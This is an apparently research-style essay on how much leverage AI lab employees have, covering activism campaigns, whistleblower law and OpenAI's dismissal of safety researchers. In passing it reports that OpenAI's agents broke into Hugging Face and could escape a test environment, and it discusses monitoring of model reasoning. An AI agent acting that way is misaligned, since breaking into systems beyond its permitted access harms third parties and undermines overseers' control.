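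Official positions can be insecure, too. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor (2024)* describes how Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved ethics workers into product teams. Working there might bring them closer to decisions, but it also means they answer to people responsible for launching products.

Engineers who build the products have more bargaining power than the ethics staff, yet they report similar trouble. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) found that even relatively powerful software engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, because they feared for their own position or the company rewarded something else. The study draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents, including people at charities and at firms outside the technology industry. It concluded that training people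 to spot problems is not enough, and that they also need help building collective power.

Ethics staff and engineers tend to see the person to convince as the product manager, who decides what a team works on from day to day. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers whether they had such power. In 25 interviews, the managers mostly described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by their leaders, rather than gatekeepers who could stop a product on their own judgement. One explained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another trusted that colleagues elsewhere in the company had already approved the tool he was using.

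The same researchers surveyed 303 people in product jobs about their use of generative AI. Precautions that took less effort were much more common. About 47% had acted to protect data privacy, 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. People whose leaders were committed to responsible AI had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of adopting each practice. People whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, the strongest association in the study.

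Odds exaggerate the difference in this case. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, for example, 14.4 times the odds would mean that about 43% did it at companies with one, a bit under nine times the share. The respondents also described both their company's policies and their own conduct, so conscientious people may simply have been more aware of the policies. Smith and colleagues list delaying a shipment among the actions that need the organisation's backing, but it was not among the practices listed in the survey, so the claim about delays rests on the interviews.

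This makes a senior ally more valuable than a company's job titles suggest. An AI lab may have a safety team, a responsible-AI group and a product manager for every model, but nobody below the top executives who can postpone a launch. Employees who want a delay should find out who can order one before spending months persuading anyone else.

### Demands that are specific and familiar

Specific demands are easier to grant than broad ones because managers can work out the cost. They are also harder to evade because employees can tell whether the company has met them. Employees in the Google walkout made both kinds of demand. Google ended forced arbitration for its full-time employees, but it responded to the broad demand to end inequality in pay and opportunity by restating its diversity goals.

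Vagueness is a particular problem in AI. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% of respondents said that they or their team had trouble using AI responsibly because it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like. A manager can sincerely agree to be more careful and then change nothing, but she has to say yes or no if employees ask for a specific test before a specific launch.

When employees ask for something specific, a company may grant exactly that and ignore their reason for asking. Specific requests also tend to favour small demands. Katrin Heucher and four colleagues reviewed 409 articles on employees who press for social change, covering employee activism, issue selling, tempered radicals and two related fields. According to the Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*, earlier research mostly documented small wins confined to one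 part of a company. The reviewers also noted that 95% of S&P 500 companies had made public commitments to positive social change, but most corporate action remained symbolic and had little to do with the main business.

Those public commitments can still help employees. The review *Driving change from within* (Alt, 2024) recommends building on promises the company has already made. Managers find it awkward to argue against their own promises, and journalists can easily write about a company that visibly breaks them. In 2025, for example, reporters said a Microsoft customer was carrying out surveillance that the company's terms of service already prohibited.

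Fitting a demand to the company's existing goals can also make it less ambitious. Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom (2026) warn in *No job title required* that when employees must justify every initiative by the usual business measures, managers may trim the most ambitious ideas before anyone tries them. Their example is M-PESA, a mobile banking service for people without bank accounts. Susie Lonie, who worked on it, recalls that the directors were not interested at first and that it survived only because the team found money outside the company. Few AI safety staff could raise outside money to fund a three-month delay.

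The review leaves an important gap, which Alt acknowledges. Researchers know much more about people who press for change than about the colleagues who block them. In an AI lab, those colleagues may include a product team that has spent a year working towards a launch and sincerely thinks the extra tests are unnecessary.

### Press attention

Publicity works mainly through H, and investors as well as customers sometimes react to it. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Protests and publicity impact business norms* (2007) describes a study of how protests affected share prices. One case was an anti-war protest that closed Disneyland for several hours in August 1970. Disney's shares fell that day, returning 4% less than the rest of the market would have predicted. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, but 4% is a large drop for a few hours of lost ticket sales, so investors may have been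 worried about the company's image.

Soule (2021), a scholar of social movements, reports that shareholder resolutions and boycotts, like protests, can make a company look like a bigger environmental risk. She also notes that activists choose their targets partly for visibility and hypocrisy, which suggests that pressure works best when it combines publicity with a company's own promises.

Abhinav Gupta questions the usual advice to target the companies that are easiest to shame. He also sees merit in starting with companies whose people are already sympathetic and using them to build momentum. At such a company, press attention may turn a private discussion into a public test of who is in charge. Executives may then refuse a demand they would otherwise have met, because conceding in public raises D.

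### Rivals that have already moved

A rival's decision can lower F. If every competitor offers partner benefits, a company gains nothing from holding out, and if every competitor postpones its models, a company that delays loses few customers. UConn Today's *LGBT Advocacy Within Companies Works* quotes a researcher who found that companies compare themselves with others and follow once major ones have changed. Who goes first also matters, as it did with partner benefits. *Out of character* found that Fortune 500 companies were more likely to create an executive post for corporate social responsibility after companies with conservative chief executives had done so.

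Rivals can also make a concession harder for a company to make. When the Pentagon demanded new terms from AI companies in 2026, Anthropic refused and several others accepted. Google employees could cite Anthropic as a precedent for refusing, but their managers could answer with the companies that had accepted.

### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases on these conditions. It includes the June 2018 letters in which staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce opposed work for American immigration and border agencies. Belfield counts these among the less clearly successful campaigns. Many of the entries are judgement calls, particularly those on what a chief executive privately thought.

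| Case | Scarce skills | Senior backing | Specific demand | Press attention | Sympathetic chief executive | Fits company's own claims | Rivals had moved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner benefits, 1990s | Varied | Often | Yes | Some | Varied | Often | For later adopters | Widely won and mostly kept |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge dropped in 2025 |
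| Border agency letters, 2018 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No clear win by 2020 |
| Google, forced arbitration, 2018–19 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | A few | Won for full-time employees |
| Amazon, climate, 2019 | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Net-zero pledge for 2040; emissions have since risen |
| Microsoft, Israeli military unit, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Some services to one unit ended |
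| Amazon, AI letter, 2025 | Partly | Yes, anonymously | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No concession by June 2026 |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract, 2026 | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | One had refused | Wording changed; contract kept |
| Google, Pentagon contract, 2026 | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | No | No | One had refused, several had accepted | Google signed |

Cases like these are useful for disproving simple rules. Press attention isn't enough to win, since all the failed campaigns had it. Employees also don't always need a rival company to move first, because Google let the Maven contract lapse while other contractors were willing to do the work.

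They are much worse at showing which condition made the difference. Google's two military disputes involved the same company and the same issue, and its engineers were scarce both times. But between 2018 and 2026 Google dropped its weapons pledge, rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government became readier to punish a refusal. Any of these changes could explain the different result. The table's nine rows are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, which can combine in 128 ways even if each is simply present or absent.

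Hindsight also affects the entries, because once a company has given way, its chief executive tends to look sympathetic and the demand tends to look specific. The 558 protests that Gupta and Briscoe studied are a better basis for generalising, but newspapers had reported all of them, so that sample leaves out private requests too.

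## Dismissal, confidentiality and legal protection for staff who speak

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it risked losing equity they had already earned. The company's exit papers gave them 60 days to sign a legal release if they wanted to keep the equity. The release included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade signers ever to criticise the company. They also could not reveal that the agreement existed.

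Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. Refusing put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI could also bar former employees from the occasional sales where they could cash out their equity, a serious threat because its shares were not publicly traded.

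The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and promised not to cancel any vested equity. It also released former employees from the agreements they had signed, except where an agreement bound both sides.

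OpenAI probably dropped the terms so quickly because doing so hardly reduced its profit, while keeping them would have given every job candidate a reason to hesitate. But a threat to take away equity can deter staff from speaking even if the company never carries it out. For someone with $2 million in equity who sees a one in ten chance of losing it, a single critical interview has an expected cost of $200,000.

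Current employees have more to lose, since dismissal means losing their salary and usually any unvested equity. Confidentiality terms can stop them from showing outsiders their evidence. An internal reporting channel may lead only to the executives they are complaining about. A leak investigation can frighten even people who have leaked nothing, because investigators may search their private messages.

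Employment terms can also hinder regulators. In July 2024, news broke that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI* reports that lawmakers then asked Altman about agreements that might have discouraged employees from reporting risks to the authorities.

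### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
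2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

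No lab is known to have adopted all four. OpenAI had already met most of the first by changing its exit papers. It also had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them. That October, it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose terms that would discourage staff from voicing safety concerns in public, and it set up an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Google DeepMind does not appear to have made a comparable promise.

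A company hotline meets only part of the second principle, because the signatories wanted employees to be able to raise concerns with people whom management does not employ. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate employees publishing its secrets and, in practice, let them judge when the other ways of raising concerns had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the signatories for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also noted that the allegations were probably thin because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. Confidentiality can therefore stop critics from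 sharing their evidence, which makes their claims look unsupported.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on the same incident and was promoting a proposal that labs avoid model designs whose reasoning humans cannot read. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing".

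The fullest account of what happened is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

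According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt was the leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three researchers into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

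On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the story and argued that it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that each had also posted an explanation on social media.

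| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he removed sensitive details before sending documents outside |
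| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed in full. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also alleged a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, without describing it. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told the public broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

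OpenAI also disputed parts of the individual accounts. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves open what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

No one disputes that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak, that it dismissed all three at the same time, or that Korbak had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt while officially working with him. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including the one to keep working with outside assessors. It has not publicly accused the three of giving the story to The Information.

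The two sides disagree about whether the researchers shared anything they should not have, and whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. Wiblin found the stated reasons weak and thought they were probably pretexts, partly because OpenAI gave each person a different one. The differing reasons are grounds for suspicion, but a genuine leak investigation might also find different violations by different people. Both explanations can be true if an employer finds a real breach but chooses dismissal over a warning because the employee has become a nuisance.

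Mowshowitz noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, though he acknowledged that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish more. Those reasons hardly explain why the company would not tell the researchers themselves, who say they have never received a written explanation of what information they mishandled. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with its specific concerns.

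Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 helps explain the outsiders' distrust. In 2023 he had written an internal memo warning that China could infiltrate OpenAI, and he gave it to board members after a hacker got into the company's systems. By Aschenbrenner's account, summarised in *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024), OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, searched for grounds to dismiss him and then cited a document that contained nothing secret. He also claimed the company told him he would have kept his job without the memo. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

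### The effect on colleagues who stayed

The three researchers' most serious claim is about staff still at OpenAI. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang thought the message to staff was that anyone who did either could be next. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance, but a company can't easily disprove it, because employees who are afraid are the least likely to say so. OpenAI replied that its researchers argue about safety every day, often in highly critical terms.

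The dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who have to guess which rule the three broke may stop talking to outside researchers altogether. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. Anthropic had recently done this for METR by telling its staff to share information except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models.

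On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

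The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees raised their concern internally, as companies usually ask staff to do first, and it made no difference.

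When OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, all three researchers criticised the terms. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Balesni recalled that assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI could choose which employees the assessors speak to. An employee with something awkward to report may not be chosen.

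### The companies' case for secrecy

AI labs have real secrets, and some people try to steal them. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In January a jury had convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

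Companies also worry about employees taking secrets to rivals. In October, OpenAI said that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased devices to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple said its investigation had found no OpenAI secrets. In the same dispute, OpenAI complained that Apple could accuse almost any departing employee of stealing trade secrets.

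Employees themselves have asked for tighter security. Former OpenAI staff told Reuters that they had warned leaders and the board for years that controls were lax. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In August, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Some critics had been demanding restrictions, so it would be unfair to treat every new one as an attempt to silence critics.

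Both sides can have a point about disappearing messages. Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they protect an employee whose phone is stolen. But they also erase the record that would show whether the employee kept the company's secrets.

Employees can report many safety concerns without revealing anything valuable to a competitor. An employee can tell a regulator that the company skipped a test without explaining how the model works. The Right to Warn signatories accepted this distinction when they excluded trade secrets from their third principle. The distinction fails when a model's design is itself the danger. The three researchers were worried about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and a lab has strong commercial reasons to keep its designs secret. An outside expert could not judge how serious the problem was without learning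 something about those designs.

Congress may add to the pressure for internal surveillance. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal to make large military AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, which might lead them to watch worried employees more closely. The suppliers would also have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of any development that poses an acute national security risk. This could help an employee who reports such a risk, because management would break the law by withholding her report.

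### Labour law and the dismissals at Amazon and Google

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. The main exception for protests is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It doesn't cover supervisors, so the senior people whose support would influence management most are often the least protected.

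In April 2020, Amazon dismissed the climate organisers Maren Costa and Emily Cunningham, who had recently taken up warehouse workers' complaints about safety during the pandemic. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. A year later, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this law, found that the dismissals were illegal retaliation. Amazon settled in September 2021, shortly before a hearing, and agreed to pay the women's lost wages and post a notice telling employees about their right to organise.

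The settlement did not decide whether the law would have protected campaigning on climate alone. Warehouse safety is plainly a working condition, but a company's emissions affect its employees mostly as they affect everyone else.

Two Supreme Court decisions explain the uncertainty. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the court held that employees may campaign on matters beyond their own workplace, but that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. In a 1953 case, television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute, and the court allowed the station to dismiss them for disloyalty. An engineer who publicly calls her employer's new model dangerous could be dismissed on similar grounds.

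Staff at an AI lab may be safer if they connect a demand to their own work. A joint petition against punishing people who report failed tests has a fairly strong claim to protection, because it concerns how the company treats its employees. A petition to delay a model because it might help terrorists has a weaker claim, although the employees may consider it far more important. Someone who posts a warning on her own may have no protection under this law, because she is not acting with or for her colleagues.

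Legal protection also depends on the form of a protest. In April 2024, Google employees staged sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees within days and about 50 in all, according to the organisers. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders. Dismissed workers complained to the labour board. Since 1939, the courts have let employers dismiss people for occupying a workplace, so any employees who merely stood nearby probably have a better case than those who took part.

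Even when an employee clearly wins a case at the labour board, a rich company may have to pay little. The board can order the company to take the employee back and pay lost earnings, but it can't impose a fine as punishment. Its interpretation of the law also changes as presidents appoint new members. In 2023 the board ruled that employers could break the law merely by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad non-disparagement terms, but staff can't count on a later board to agree.

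### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that someone has broken a law. This works well for fraud, but an AI lab can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. No general federal whistleblower law covers private companies. Most state laws also protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues, though New York's is an exception.

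The Hugging Face breach illustrates the gap in legal protection. If an employee had foreseen that the model might escape its test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her, because the breach would not yet have happened and running a risky test is not in itself a crime.

California narrowed the gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects them if they report violations of the law itself. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports that her company skipped a test it promised is reporting a breach of the law, even if she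 can't show that a catastrophe was likely.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to the state's AI law that restricted who was eligible for protection. The final version covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who comes across a problem may not qualify. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act, so a message to a journalist, METR or Ryan Greenblatt would not be protected.

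SB 53 does help when it is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

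Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who files a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. This puts part of the Right to Warn letter's second principle into law, although the channel does not have to reach an independent organisation.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even when no law has been broken and no catastrophe is involved. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

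Federal law has applied this standard to government employees for decades, but applying it to AI may be harder because experts disagree so widely about the risks. Before his dismissal, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Many researchers sincerely hold such a view, but a court might not consider it specific. A report that the company's monitoring misses a particular kind of behaviour in a particular model would be much more likely to qualify. The Act would therefore help employees who have evidence about one system more than those who mainly worry about the industry's overall direction.

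The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers as still pushing to add measures to the defence bill at the start of December. If the protections don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

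European law leaves a smaller gap because it regulates more of what the labs do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a company that ignores a grave danger may be breaking the law. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has expressly covered reports of breaches of that Act. The Directive protects employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, and a company can't remove the protection by contract. It can also cover people who go to the press, for example when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

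A researcher employed in San Francisco could report a breach to the European authorities, but a European court probably could not get her job back. Britain is outside the EU, and its own rules protect workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Workers who go public must meet stricter conditions than those who tell their employer. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who tells her managers about a danger that breaks no law therefore has stronger legal protection than most colleagues doing the same work in California.

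## How much leverage AI lab staff have and which way they use it

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced its board to reverse the dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. This is the best evidence that lab employees have leverage, but they used it to restore a chief executive the board had stopped trusting, and they asked for no safety commitment.

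### Five days at OpenAI

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that this structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on managers keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). By late 2023, she and other directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them.

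Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also chief scientist and a director, shared these doubts. He wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board acted for more than one reason, citing Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight. In court, Altman rejected this account of him.

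On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision about a minute before the public. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed him. McCauley testified that the board then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

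On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. The directors agreed in principle to resign but let the deadline pass. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving.

By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own, and OpenAI's staff had published a letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the signatories as saying they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. To prevent this, the board would have to reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint two new independent directors, and all the current directors would have to resign. The Irish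 Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. They included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

The board yielded late on Tuesday and brought Altman back as chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board. The staff got only part of what they had asked for, because one old director stayed, neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at first, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

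### The share sale

When the board acted, OpenAI had nearly completed one of the occasional deals that let employees sell their shares. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) reported that the offer would close at the start of December.

Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the purchase on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected either no sale or a lower price. After Altman returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track at the original valuation.

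An employee who wanted to protect this money therefore had good reason to sign, whatever she thought of Altman. That reason grew stronger as colleagues signed, because if almost everyone else left, anyone who had refused would be working at a nearly empty company and holding nearly worthless shares.

Colleagues called and messaged people who hesitated to sign, and Wccftech relays reports that some employees felt pressured. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. The 97% who signed therefore thought signing was their best option, but they did not necessarily all want Altman back.

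Other motives fit the evidence too. Many employees admired Altman, and the board had explained itself badly, so someone with no shares might also have signed. The letter accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission and employees", so both sides claimed to be defending the mission. The public record does not show how many signatories cared mainly about the mission and how many about the share sale.

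### Why the threat worked, and for whom

The threat was credible partly because employees had somewhere to go together. A researcher who resigns alone leaves behind her colleagues, computing power and half-finished work. Microsoft offered to hire the whole staff, so the team could have carried on much as before under the same leaders. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return and testified that Microsoft had sought clarity from the board while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. Those preparations put pressure on the board even if Microsoft made no demands.

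The threat was also partly a bluff. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match everyone's pay, and one employee doubted that this would replace the equity staff would lose, according to Wccftech. Another said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft because it was so slow. But the directors could not test the threat without risking the company. OpenAI's $86 billion valuation came to about $112 million per employee, and most of that value would have been hard to keep without the staff.

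In the inequality for when companies give way, the loss from refusing was almost the whole company. By conceding, the directors lost their authority and two of them lost their seats, but the business lost nothing. Employees who threatened to leave over a dangerous product would face the opposite situation. The chief executive and investors would probably oppose them, no rival would be likely to hire the whole staff to release a model later, and meeting the demand would lower the value of their colleagues' shares.

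OpenAI's staff also weakened its board, the body best placed to order a delay. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 the company disbanded her team, which studied the risks of advanced AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control. Campbell left because she saw no other role where she could do the work she wanted. Few of the 747 signatories could have foreseen those later decisions, and it would be unfair to blame them. But a board that has just lost to its staff will probably hesitate to remove the chief executive again.

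Brookings cites the crisis as one of several signs that AI staff may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. It argues that employees have this power because they are hard to replace, and that they often care more than executives about risks and have less to gain from maximising the company's stock price. The crisis supports the first claim but counts against the last, since the staff's biggest victory also rescued a sale of their own stock.

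### Money

Employees' shareholdings have grown greatly since 2023. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) reports that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a company valuation of roughly $500 billion. Augment is a marketplace for private shares and has an interest in making such sales look attractive, but its figures are specific. More than 600 people took part, and about 75 reached the limit of $30 million each. Those 75 would have received around $2.25 billion in total, leaving an average of at most about $8.3 million for each of the others.

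A shareholding this large can bias someone against delay even if she takes the danger seriously. Suppose an engineer holds $10 million in unsold shares, and a three-month delay would reduce their value by 5%, or $500,000. If the delay also removed a 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company, that would be worth only $100,000 to her as a shareholder. The delay would raise the expected value of her shares only if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than five percentage points.

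Money can also make people more independent. An engineer who has already sold $8 million of shares can resign without worrying about her rent. Someone whose wealth is mostly in shares she has yet to earn or can't sell has much less freedom to leave.

The planned stock market listings will strengthen both effects. Anthropic's could value the company at $2 trillion, according to a Reuters analysis summarised in the Greek news report *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα* (Reporter.gr, September 2026). In the months before a listing, employees have a strong reason to avoid anything that might postpone it or lower the share price. Once an initial waiting period after the listing has passed, they can usually sell their shares whenever they like, so management can no longer control their access to cash. But the share price will also react within minutes to every announced delay, and employees will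 see how much a safety decision has cost them.

### Beliefs about the race

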